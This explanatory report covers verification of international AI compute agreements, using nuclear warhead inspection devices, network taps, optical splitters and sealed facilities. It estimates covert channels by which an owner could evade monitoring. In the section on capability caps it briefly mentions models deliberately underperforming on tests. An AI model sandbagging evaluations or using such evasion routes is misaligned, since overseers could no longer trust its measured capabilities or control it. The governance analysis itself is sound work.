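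In 2000, American scientists demonstrated a prototype verification device to a Russian delegation. It used five computers to check six attributes, including the plutonium's age and symmetry. The scientists measured a real nuclear weapon component, and the Russians saw only the device's lights. The mass threshold was 500 grams because the United States had already declassified the fact that every plutonium core in its weapons contained at least that much. The demonstration showed that a host could trust a device with a classified object, but the Americans had built this one, and Russia had not authenticated it.

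The three parties agreed that they would have to design, manufacture, test and authenticate any final equipment together. The American and Russian governments declared the study complete before the parties had finished working out how to do this. Mayhew thinks that with more time they could probably have solved this problem and resolved disputes over cost and over when material could leave monitoring, and blames the outcome mainly on fading political will.

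The laboratories continued their work without the initiative. At Sarov, a Russian weapons laboratory built a device called the AVNG, which its engineers had designed with American colleagues. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes three days of tests in June 2009. The device had separate lights to indicate the presence of plutonium, a mass above 2 kilograms and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. The operators measured plutonium sources of 1 and 3.5 kilograms, and a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. All the lights were correct. When the operators opened a door or cut the power, the device shut down as planned.

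The American observers could not enter the secure area, so they followed the tests by telephone from a conference room and watched a video each afternoon. To check that the video was new, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. The baggage tag served the same purpose as the random number in an attestation.

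The AVNG also had an open mode, which displayed all the data from unclassified items. The device identified these items by grooves in their containers. A rigged device could therefore have worked correctly in open mode and shown green lights for anything in a container without grooves. The operators did fill in a groove so that the device would treat a known source as classified, which was a useful check. But they knew which source it was and could have used a hidden switch, although there is no sign that they did. No classified object went into the AVNG during the tests, and the IAEA never authenticated the device.

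### The UK–Norway device

The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, was the first project of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Each country built a prototype to a joint design, according to Hoibraten (2011). They first tried the prototypes in June 2009, during an exercise at a mock dismantling site in Norway. Norway played the nuclear-armed host, Britain played the inspector, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium.

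A later version checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above a threshold. In 2012 the team tested it at Dounreay, in Scotland, on plutonium samples of several hundred grams, and then improved its accuracy. In 2014 they tested it again on internationally recognised plutonium standards. They also wrote the software in both an ordinary programming language and low-level code to see which would be easier to authenticate. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries, still calls the device a "research tool" and says several factors would make it difficult to use in real inspections.

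In a 2010 exercise at a British weapons site, Norway's inspectors could not judge how well a radiation detector would work with the warhead containers, because the hosts would not explain, for security reasons, how the containers were built. The inspectors also knew too little about the building to rule out a faked measurement. A verifier would have a similar problem if it did not know how a guarantee processor was connected to the AI chip.

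### A device built from an Apple IIe

Kütt and Glaser, working at Princeton and Hamburg, tried to make their inspection device easier to trust by using very old electronics. Their prototype runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip and rebuilt its circuit transistor by transistor. Because the processor was designed in the 1970s, before anyone had imagined such an inspection device, its designers could hardly have planted a backdoor for one.

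The prototype sorts about 262,000 gamma rays by energy into 12 bands and compares the number in each band with a template:

χ² = sum over the 12 bands of (M − T)² ÷ T

M is the measured count in a band, and T is the template's count. If the template has 10,000 gamma rays in a band and the device measures 10,300, that band adds 9 to the score. The device rejects any object that scores above an agreed limit.

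Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source to represent a genuine warhead and added a weak caesium source to it to represent a fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate. At the radiation levels they expect in a real inspection, a measurement would take two or three minutes. They did not test the device on plutonium or uranium.

The rest of the device is harder to verify. It needs another chip to turn the detector's signals into numbers, and inspectors would have to confirm that a supposedly old processor was not a modern copy. Kütt and Glaser suggest examining it with X-rays. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) objects that vintage computers still rely on stored software, which someone has to authenticate. It presents an analogue circuit instead, which distinguished enriched from depleted uranium without revealing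 other information about the isotopes. Engineers would have to change the circuit's components to make it measure anything else.

### Zero-knowledge warhead verification

Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) proposes comparing two objects without ever recording the secret data. The method uses bubble detectors, in which neutrons produce visible bubbles. In its simplest form, it works like this:

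1. The host privately prepares two identical sets of detectors. It gives each detector a starting number of bubbles, equal to an agreed total minus the number that neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would add.
2. The inspector chooses at random which set to place behind a trusted reference warhead and which behind the object under inspection.
3. A neutron source shines through both objects and adds bubbles to the detectors.
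4. Both sides count the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector shows the agreed total, apart from random variation.

Suppose a detector that started empty would finish with about 1,200 bubbles if no object were there. Behind a thick part of the warhead, where neutrons will add only 500 bubbles, the host uses a detector that starts with 700. Behind a thin part, where they will add 900, the host uses one that starts with 300. Both detectors finish at about 1,200, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's shape. If a fake let through enough neutrons to add 600 bubbles instead of 500, the first detector would finish at about 1,300, a difference of 100, compared with typical random variation of only about 35.

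The host could prepare one set of detectors to match a fake, but the inspector's random choice would put that set behind the wrong object half the time. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the inspector's confidence as 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. The design stays secret only if the host is honest, because mismatched detectors can reveal part of it. This gives the host another reason not to cheat.

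Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a cover. When the objects matched, the bubble counts varied only as much as chance would predict. The detectors clearly revealed when someone had swapped the two sides of the pattern or added or removed a steel cube. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium gave a borderline result, which chance alone would produce 1.3 per cent of the time. The researchers say the method still needs tests with nuclear material and other neutron energies.

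Other researchers have since worked on telling isotopes apart. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed experimentally that a method sensitive to both isotopes and shape was feasible, with physical encryption to hide the details. All such comparisons need a reference warhead known to be genuine, and *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) calls establishing one an open question.

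| Device | Designed by | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| American prototype, 2000 | United States | A nuclear weapon component; unclassified plutonium |
| AVNG, 2009 | Russia and the United States | Plutonium sources of 1 and 3.5 kg; a decoy |
| UK–Norway device, 2009–2014 | Britain and Norway | Cobalt; later, plutonium samples |
| Zero-knowledge comparison, 2016 | Princeton-led team | Aluminium and steel cubes |
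| Apple IIe device, 2019 | Kütt and Glaser | Cobalt and caesium sources |

Of these devices, only the one that the host designed alone measured part of a real weapon.

### Did three decades of work fail?

Cankaya argues against mutually trusted AI chips partly by claiming that three decades of nuclear research produced nothing more complex than "extremely minimal ASICs", chips designed for a single task.

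Kütt and Glaser list eight prototype verification devices, all of which use commercial processors, from the 6502 used in early Apple computers to a much faster modern chip running Linux. Experts from two rival states agreed on the design of the AVNG, which filled a shielded room and contained several computers. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, concludes that adversaries can design a measurement system together, but that doing so takes a great deal of work.

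But agreeing on a design is easier than trusting the finished device. Kütt and Glaser count a system as successful only if the host allowed it to measure classified objects and the inspector had high confidence in the result. They say no system had met both conditions in thirty years. Luke admits that jointly measuring known plutonium sources was not an ideal way to authenticate the AVNG.

Politics explains why no treaty used these devices, but not why they remained so hard to authenticate. Britain and Norway, which are allies and had no treaty at stake, still did not consider their device ready for use after eight years. Cankaya is therefore right that nobody has built a digital device that both sides of a nuclear inspection would trust, but one may still be possible, especially if it is as simple as a counter.

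### Lessons for AI chips

An AI chip would be a much harder case than any of these devices. An H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as a 6502. An information barrier works for minutes or hours at a time, and the two sides can repeat a doubtful measurement. A compute counter would have to run continuously for years, perhaps in a building the verifier never enters, so faults would be routine. Cankaya warns that the verifier cannot tell from a failed check whether the cause was cheating or a technical error, and that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how to investigate such faults and how much more the prover must disclose at each stage.

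An old processor might add up counts from many chips, but the circuit that counts the operations has to connect to a modern AI chip. Bubble detectors have no close equivalent for AI chips. The most obvious physical trace of a chip's arithmetic is its energy use, but the A100 measurements described earlier show that the two are only loosely related. The idea of never recording the secret does apply to chips, because a counter that receives only a signal for each block of operations has no access to the model's weights.

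Luke mainly advises defining the problem narrowly before designing anything. The AVNG's engineers had only three attributes to measure and had agreed from the start that all three needed protection. Luke considers general research into "advanced information barriers" a waste of resources. Mayhew worries more that if engineers wait for a treaty, political support may disappear before the equipment is ready. A compute counter could address both concerns, since engineers can agree on what counts as an operation before anyone negotiates a limit.

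They would have to work faster than the AVNG's designers, who met twice a year and held monthly conference calls. Luke says that the project took much too long, partly because of budgets and policy decisions, and that staff turnover delayed it further. If a counter took as long, it would be several generations of AI chips behind by the time it was ready.

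## Checks on the cables instead of the chip

States could avoid much of this delay by leaving the AI chips alone and recording what enters and leaves the data centre. A network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable, works the same way whatever chips are at the other end, so it would suit Huawei's chips, older imports and smuggled chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that records this traffic without any processor that both sides have to trust. Cankaya's draft system overview, which argues against mutually trusted chips, describes a complete verification system based on such taps.

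### Where the taps go

The chips in a data centre exchange far more data with one another than with the outside world. The outside cables carry customers' questions, the model's replies, files and maintenance commands. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on these cables would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price, and taps on the internal cables about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. In Frankfurt, Deutsche Börse has used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp trading traffic, because European financial rules require such records.

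Taps on the outside cables cannot detect a secret calculation directly, but they make it hard to get the results out. If a state secretly trained a model, the finished weights would have to pass a tap to leave the building. If it kept the weights inside and served the model to outside users, the taps would record replies that no declared model could reproduce.

Checks on the cables work only if every route out of the building has a tap. Customers' traffic usually arrives encrypted, so the tap would sit just behind the equipment that decrypts it. Alternatively, the owner could store the encryption keys and supply them when the verifier requests a check.

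### From a question to a verified reply

Suppose a customer sends a question to a monitored data centre. In Cankaya's system, the record of it would go through these steps:

1. The question arrives over a tapped cable and the model's reply leaves over the same cable. The tap copies both, mixed in with everything else on the cable.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, without interpreting their contents.
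3. The verifier receives only the hashes, which are commitments to the traffic. The owner gets a copy of each hash and checks it against its own copy of the traffic.
4. The owner stores the traffic and a list showing which hashes belong to which questions and replies.
5. Later, perhaps months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice to a sealed facility inside the owner's data centre.
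6. The owner gives the facility the original traffic for those hashes, the model and the settings that produced the reply. Computers in the facility hash the traffic again and compare.
7. The computers run the model on the same question and check that it gives the same reply. They can also check the agreement's rules, for example that the model is on an approved list.
8. If the computers reach the same verdict, they release a minimal result in an agreed format. When everything is in order, this may be just the list of hashes they checked.

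A hash rarely covers exactly one reply. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and a 120-token reply is followed by a 70-token reply. The first hash then covers all of the first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second. The owner's list has to show which parts of which replies each hash covers so that the facility can reconstruct the right 150 packets.

An owner that cannot produce traffic matching a hash fails the check outright. If the traffic matches but the model gives a different reply, the two sides have to investigate. If the computers disagree, no result leaves the facility and the disagreement leads to an investigation.

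The groups of packets must be large enough that the verifier cannot guess their contents from the hash. A hash of a single token would hide nothing, because a language model has only about 200,000 possible tokens and the verifier could hash them all in advance. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together prevents such guessing.

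The owner also has to store a great deal of data. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could send out about 1.26 million terabytes a year if it used the most wasteful common format. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that enough hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. The archive would itself be a security risk, since it would contain all the customers' prompts and the model's responses.

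### How many records to check

As with the sampling of finished processors, random checks are likely to catch widespread cheating. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96 per cent chance of detecting misreporting that affects 0.1 per cent of records. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre.

At 150 packets per hash, 3,200 hashes cover 480,000 tokens, which one GPU from the storage example produces in four minutes. Checking them would take longer because the facility also has to process the questions and recreate the original conditions, but the check would still need only a tiny fraction of the data centre's computing power.

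The 96 per cent figure covers only false records, not work that leaves no record. To rule out secret calculations whose results stay in the building, the verifier would have to show that the declared work kept the chips fully occupied. That requires either accounting for the chips' use, for which power meters proved imprecise, or tapping the internal cables as well.

Internal taps would matter most for limits on training, because training sends little data out until the weights are finished. But Baker and colleagues calculate that a single internal tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to record random samples of the traffic. Tapping the connections between individual chips would also require modifying some of the most advanced and secret parts of the hardware.

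### Optical splitters

The owner would not normally let a verifier's device read its traffic, and the verifier would not trust a device that the owner had built. Cankaya and colleagues deal with this by letting each side watch what the other's equipment sends. They use passive optical splitters, which divide the light from one glass fibre between two. The simplest kind is made by fusing the cores of two fibres together. A splitter has no power supply, software or logic, so inspectors from both sides can check it under a microscope.

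The verifier's processor calculates the hashes and sends them along a fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the owner a copy of everything sent. The owner calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the verifier's processor sent anything else.

The verifier's processor might still hide a signal in the timing or physical properties of the light. To prevent this, the owner's equipment receives the hashes, converts them to electrical signals and sends them on as new light at a time it sets. The owner could alter the hashes at this step, so a second splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's processor, which checks that the hashes are unchanged.

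The gateway also contains a device that overwrites details of network messages that the owner could use to hide data. Some of the replacements have to be random, and whoever chose them could hide data in them, so the two states would generate them together by exchanging hashes first, as they could for the seeds of a cryptographic standard.

With this arrangement, a state doesn't have to determine whether a rival's processor works as claimed, the problem that makes it so difficult to produce a chip both states trust. Both states still have to trust the glass parts and their connections. Cankaya suggests making the parts easy to swap so that inspectors can take any of them to a laboratory at short notice.

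### Inside the sealed facility

The taps reveal very little to the verifier, but inside the sealed facility, computers supplied by the verifier work directly on the owner's weights and customers' data. Cankaya proposes using at least three small clusters with different hardware and software: one that the owner's state trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Splitters give every cluster the same inputs, and the results can leave the facility only if they match.

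A computer simple enough to secure against every software attack would be too slow to run a large model. Each party's small trusted computer would therefore send the calculation to an ordinary AI chip and compare the chip's result with the one the owner claimed. The chip would never receive the claimed result, so a tampered chip could not fake a match.

Leaking even a few bits could matter here. A computer could be programmed to convey one bit by causing a fault, so the two sides would need to agree on a maximum number of faults. But the whole facility might fit into three server racks, and guards can protect a room that size much more strictly than an entire data centre.

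*Verification for International AI Governance* instead proposes a neutral data centre that both states would build and secure together. This would leave fewer facilities to protect, but owners would have to send their secrets there in encrypted form. In Cankaya's system, secrets never leave the owner's site, even encrypted. Baker and colleagues describe a way to share control of such a facility. The verifier's staff would run the computers in an inner room. The owner's guards would control an outer room, block radio signals and wires, and check anything the staff took out.

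Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually remove the need for a sealed facility. The owner would prove that a particular model had produced a reply without the verifier's equipment ever touching the data. Cankaya starts from a published system in which one A100 takes 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 GPUs, or 0.05 per cent of a fleet of 200,000, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them were valid, the verifier would have 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.028 per cent of the replies broke the rules. Cankaya keeps proofs as a second option because larger models would take more computation to check and current proofs do not reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

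### How much could still get out

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an owner could still send out about 40 megabits of hidden data a second. This assumes 200,000 GPUs all serving users at full capacity, and an owner that controls every reply. At that rate, the owner could send out a stolen or secretly trained one-terabyte model in less than three days. For a cluster of 25,000 chips, the same calculation gives 5 megabits a second, so sending the model would take about 18 days.

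The limit is much more effective against training across several sites. In the earlier example of a model with a trillion weights, each gradient update is two terabytes, which would take about four and a half days to send at 40 megabits a second. All 800,000 updates would take about 10,000 years. The gateway could therefore rule out ordinary training between a monitored data centre and a hidden one, but it could not yet guarantee that no model ever leaked.

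Most of the 40 megabits comes from small differences that the verifier has to tolerate when it runs a model again. AI chips round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order gives a slightly different result. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether a verifier could reproduce the rounding exactly. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when they used the same chip model, software, number format, division of work between chips, and number of requests processed at once. Only the number of requests changes while a model is serving users, so the owner would have to record one extra integer for each step. The exceptions came from a few routines that added numbers in a random order.

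A verifier may not have the owner's type of chip. *EigenAI* (2026) reports tests in which results always matched between two H100 machines but never between an A100 and an H100. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact results of four types of Nvidia GPU, and confirmed that it worked for a complete pass through an AI model with 4 billion parameters. The program is a proof of concept, and an expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating an AI chip costs roughly 10,000 times as much as using one. A verifier might therefore do better to run the owner's type of chip under the control of the verifier's own small computer.

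If exact matching worked on large commercial clusters, the bound on hidden traffic would fall far below 40 megabits a second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has already published software for its V4 models that gives the same results however many requests a chip handles at once, reportedly with little loss of speed. But *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists many more things to record, including driver versions, the state of temporary memory and the order of requests, and warns that even this is no "unconditional guarantee" of an exact match.

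These figures don't cover data that leaves by other routes, such as radio signals or power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second, but not to eliminate them. A hidden calculation could therefore still be worthwhile if its answer is very short.

### What engineers have yet to test

As of June 2026, the gateway existed only as a design. Researchers had built its main components separately, including a device that cleans up network messages at 100 gigabits a second. But that device, a reprogrammed commercial switch, was designed for an owner who trusted it. Cankaya and colleagues' simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second. They think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, with one AI server, one gateway and one server for checking. Specialists in both computer and physical security would then need to test it by attacking it.

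A demonstration with one server would leave some of the hardest problems unsolved. Much of the traffic leaving a data centre has nothing to do with users' questions, and nobody yet knows how much of it a verifier could reproduce or explain. Cankaya also asks how the two sides would install the taps securely, power them and send an alarm when their processors disagreed.

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The estimated cost of taps on the outside cables is far below both targets, but it excludes the guards, shielding and sealed facilities.

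*Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chip within several months of concentrated work, because most of these devices could be made without the most advanced chip factories. Guarantee processors built into AI chips would take years longer. However, the report says the cost and time of installing network devices on a large scale remain uncertain.

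### The six layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centres are hidden. They describe six layers of evidence that could each contribute to all four tasks. The last column of the table covers what each layer would require of a state that distrusts the verifier.

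| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | What the owner has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | The same chip has to be both fast and secure | Circuits or firmware that the rival has approved |
| Network taps | Devices sample traffic and computers compare it with declared work | The most revealing taps need redesigned hardware | Monitoring devices on its cables |
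| Physical sensors | Meters measure power and similar signals, and computers re-run samples of the work | Imprecise | Sensors in its buildings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Regular private contact between its staff and foreign officials |
| Interviews | Officials look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully | Questioning of its staff |
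| Intelligence work | States use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Nothing, since it needs no consent |

The gateway belongs to the second layer. The taps that Baker and colleagues had in mind would mostly sit between servers or chips, and both sides would examine and approve the same device. Cankaya and colleagues instead put their gateway at the edge of the data centre and do not require approval of any processor. The gateway helps with the first and third tasks and the sealed facility can handle the second, but neither can find a hidden data centre.

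Taps and sensors both depend on secure computers, where someone has to check the evidence they produce by running part of the work again. A weakness in those computers would damage both layers at once.

The layers that rely on people could start soonest because they need little new technology. They work better when many people know about a project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, excluding Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini named 1,254. Baker and colleagues warn that these layers will weaken as AI takes over more of the work. The layers may also be weak in China, where an engineer who reported a violation to American officials would risk prosecution for spying unless the treaty changed Chinese law.

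### Sovereignty costs

Monitoring the cables would appeal to a state that fears foreign control of its chips, because it would not have to accept added circuits in them, foreign keys or forced updates. But it would have to admit the verifier's equipment and inspectors to its data centres.

| Concern | Signed compute count from the chip | Taps and a sealed facility |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted silicon | Both states must trust the counter and its root of trust | Each state trusts only its own processors |
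| Remote disablement | The owner must check that the chip has no off switch | No connection to the chip's controls |
| Location | A relay can keep sites secret | The verifier must know every monitored site |
| Inspectors | Could examine sampled chips at an agreed place | Must have access to the data centre |
| Model weights | A simple counter never handles them | Checks bring them into contact with the verifier's computers |
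| Chips already in use | Need an added device | Need no changes |

The gateway could still disrupt a data centre, though much less than withholding an operating licence could. It holds messages briefly before sending them on, so an accidental or deliberate fault could cut the data centre off from its customers. The chips would keep running, and the owner's staff could reconnect the cables to bypass the gateway, but the verifier would then treat the site as unmonitored.

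Physical monitoring would be the greater burden. Cankaya's system requires continuous records of who enters the data centre and which equipment they touch. It also needs guards or cameras around the building and sensors for suspicious radio signals and sounds. The sensors would send only an alarm, but inspectors would also make random visits to examine the optical parts and check who made each device. The owner could insist that inspection teams include people from different backgrounds who watch one another. The owner's staff could accompany the inspectors throughout, as is normal in nuclear inspections.

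Disclosing the address of a large commercial data centre may reveal little, because such buildings are hard to hide from satellites. *Verification for International AI Governance* advises states to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors see nothing else of value. Disclosure and inspection are harder to accept for military clusters.

The same report suggests putting military AI chips in standard shipping containers. Engineers from both states would inspect and seal each container at a joint facility. The owner would then move it to a secret location and keep it in contact with the verifier through the owner's own network. If a chip failed, the owner would have to leave it broken or bring the container back for another inspection. The container's signals might also reveal its location. The report calls the idea highly speculative and adds that states could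 permit only inference in the containers and keep all major training in large data centres with known addresses.

Under a reciprocal treaty, American companies would face the same demands. Chinese inspectors would visit data centres in Virginia and Texas, and Chinese-made computers would process unreleased American models in the sealed facilities. Washington might find that harder to accept than an exchange of signed totals, particularly because American developers generally have more secret weights to protect.

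A treaty could combine the two approaches, with taps at commercial data centres and signed compute counts from military ones. Each state would then keep the locations of its military data centres secret, but its rival would have less evidence about them than about the commercial ones, even though it would worry about them more.

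## Which agreements minimal reports can verify

A compute total and a cluster count don't reveal what the computing was for. These two figures might therefore be nearly enough to verify an agreement that limits a quantity, but verifying limits on how people use AI would require taps, inspectors or both.

### Six kinds of agreement

The table assumes that a state has declared all its chips and that their counters are accurate, which are the best possible conditions for minimal reports.

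| Agreement | Total compute | Cluster size | What the verifier would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of large training runs | Helps | Helps | A count for each run the state announces |
| Cap on the compute of any one run | Suffices for a site whose whole total is under the cap; otherwise helps | Helps | A count for each run, or evidence that the other work was inference |
| Cap on the number of chips | Helps a little | Helps if the reports cover every cluster | A chip count and a registry |
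| Pause on training | Suffices if the chips are idle; otherwise nearly useless | Helps if owners split their chips into small groups | Evidence that busy chips are only serving users |
| Rules on deployment, such as using only approved models | Useless | Useless | Records of what the chips ran |
| Bans on particular uses | Useless | Useless | Records of requests and replies, and ordinary investigation |

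Notification agreements require the least from the reports. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Cloud companies would confirm the notification before renting out the chips. Compute totals would add a check. If a state had announced no large runs but one of its clusters reported five times the threshold, the total would not prove a breach, but the verifier could ask what the chips had been used for. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds in a similar way in domestic law, as a first filter that leads to notification and closer scrutiny.

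If an agreement caps the number of chips, a reported total establishes only a minimum, because it leaves out idle chips. Aarne and Petrie think a cap on a country's data-centre computing would need only effective tracking of the chip supply chain, not guarantee processors.

During a pause on training, cluster size would be more useful than the total, because a country that kept running models for users would still report a high total. If its chips were in small groups with slow links outside each group, the country at least couldn't train a large model quickly.

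Neither figure helps verify agreements on deployment or use. A 1,000-token reply from the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, or two seconds of one chip's time. The count is the same whether the reply is a plan for an advertising campaign or for a covert influence campaign. Even a full record of the calculation may not show whether a use is harmful. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model that searches a computer system for weaknesses, which is equally useful to the system's owner and to an attacker.

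### The dispute over totals

Cankaya expects that neither a model's total training compute nor the share of computing a state devotes to training would be enough to expose covert development or deployment. The argument starts from rules that the United States, China and others might agree on:

- Developers would keep their models' written reasoning readable to human supervisors.
- They would report each AI system during and after training, with commitments to all its intermediate versions.
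- Each system would need approval before anyone used it, even inside the company that made it.
- Certain uses, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns, would be illegal.

Cankaya considers the hardest violation to catch to be a state secretly using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. The chips, the model and the amount of computing could all match the declaration. Cankaya therefore wants the network taps to provide evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model.

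This is a convincing case against minimal reports for that treaty, but none of the treaty's rules limits a quantity, and the objection is weaker against a simple cap on training compute. A cheat could still hide a forbidden run among the legitimate work in a fleet total, but a guarantee processor that attached a count to each model would make this much harder. Whether minimal reports are enough also depends heavily on how small a violation can be and still matter. Cankaya leaves this open, asking readers whether a cheat would need several covert runs to defeat a treaty's purpose and how large those runs would have to be.

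Aarne and Petrie call caps on model size, training data or total FLOP "relatively feasible" compared with other ways to stop one state from getting too far ahead. A cap on what models can do would be more robust but would require tests that a developer could not cheat by making its model underperform. A promise not to develop technology that undermines other countries' nuclear deterrents might eventually require monitoring a state's entire research system.

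Cankaya and Aarne and Petrie disagree less than they seem to, because Cankaya objects to relying on totals alone, and Aarne and Petrie assume guarantee processors that can do more than report a national total. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that a state could obey a training cap and use its remaining computing power for AI systems that look for better training methods.

A more modest reason to start with totals is that they could build confidence before any treaty exists. Aarne and Petrie suggest that developers who can see their rivals following a norm will feel less pressure to break it, and that informal checks could grow into a formal agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board would also begin with self-reporting or cryptographic records, because advanced on-chip verification would take several years. The United States and China might each start with one commercial data centre whose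 address is already public. They would learn how often counters fail and whether their definitions of an operation agree, but little about each other's intentions, since a state with a secret project could report honestly from every site it chose to include.

Even this would require AI developers to reveal information about their training compute, which they generally keep secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic accepted a commercial cost when it disclosed a rough figure in December 2026.

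### How long a compute limit stays useful

Anthropic announced on 4 December that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported a California law on AI safety. Since June it has proposed 10^25 instead, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

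backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post points out that the figure includes the later stages of training, so Anthropic did not reach it by leaving part of the work out. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models might not include the strongest ones. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0, from Anthropic's most capable public line, took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods discovered since would reduce this to about 10^26. These are one commenter's estimates, but Anthropic's wording does leave room for them. The disclosure shows that a limit of 10^26 would miss many frontier models, not that it would miss all of them.

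The limit also becomes less useful each year as developers find ways to get the same capability from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into a single scale so that they could compare models of different ages. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continued, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability would fall like this:

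| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Time on the 25,000-chip cluster | 116 days | 19 days | 3 days |
| Chips needed to finish in 116 days | 25,000 | 4,200 | 700 |
| Time on a 128-chip pod | 62 years | 10 years | 1.7 years |

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would offset only about 15 months of such progress. Even the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 would allow the capability that takes 10^26 today after about two years and seven months. A cluster cap would also weaken over time. After three years, a 128-chip pod could reach the same capability in only about 105 days, even with no improvement in the chips.

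The true rate could be much lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that estimated it at roughly twofold to sixfold a year. At the twofold rate, 2.5 × 10^25 operations would still be needed after two years, and the draft treaty's limit would hold for more than six years.

Many improvements also work best in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a method saves 10 per cent in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Past gains seem to have followed this pattern. One estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits the 6,930-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 into a factor of 2,700 from changes that depend on scale and a factor of only about 2.6 from the rest. Covert developers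 with few chips may therefore benefit less than the table suggests, and the figures become less reliable the further they are extrapolated.

Aarne and Petrie answer the efficiency objection by arguing that better methods also help whoever trains the largest models. They say an agreement needs to govern only the most capable models at any given time, because states with more computing can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. Whether this reply works depends on the purpose of the cap. Suppose two states may each train models with up to 10^26 operations, and training becomes six times more efficient each year. After two years, a state that secretly used 2.8 × 10^24 operations would get only a model that either state could have trained openly at the start. The cap would still help to keep the rivals level. But an open run of 10^26 operations would by then be equivalent to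 3.6 × 10^27 with today's methods, so the cap would not have stopped either state from building far more dangerous models.

The reply also assumes that both states know the same training methods. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and a similar efficiency gap between two countries would not appear in any compute total.

A limit could use a measure closer to capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in response. Loss is a single number, so reporting it would disclose little. However, a verifier could check it only by running the model on agreed text, which would give trusted computers access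 to the weights. Loss also doesn't measure what the model learns in the second stage, when developers train it to solve problems and write code.

### Undeclared chips

An accurate report from declared chips contains no information about undeclared ones. If a state declared a million chips and hid another 10,000, its signed total would be the same as if the hidden chips didn't exist, and a zero-knowledge proof would be just as valid.

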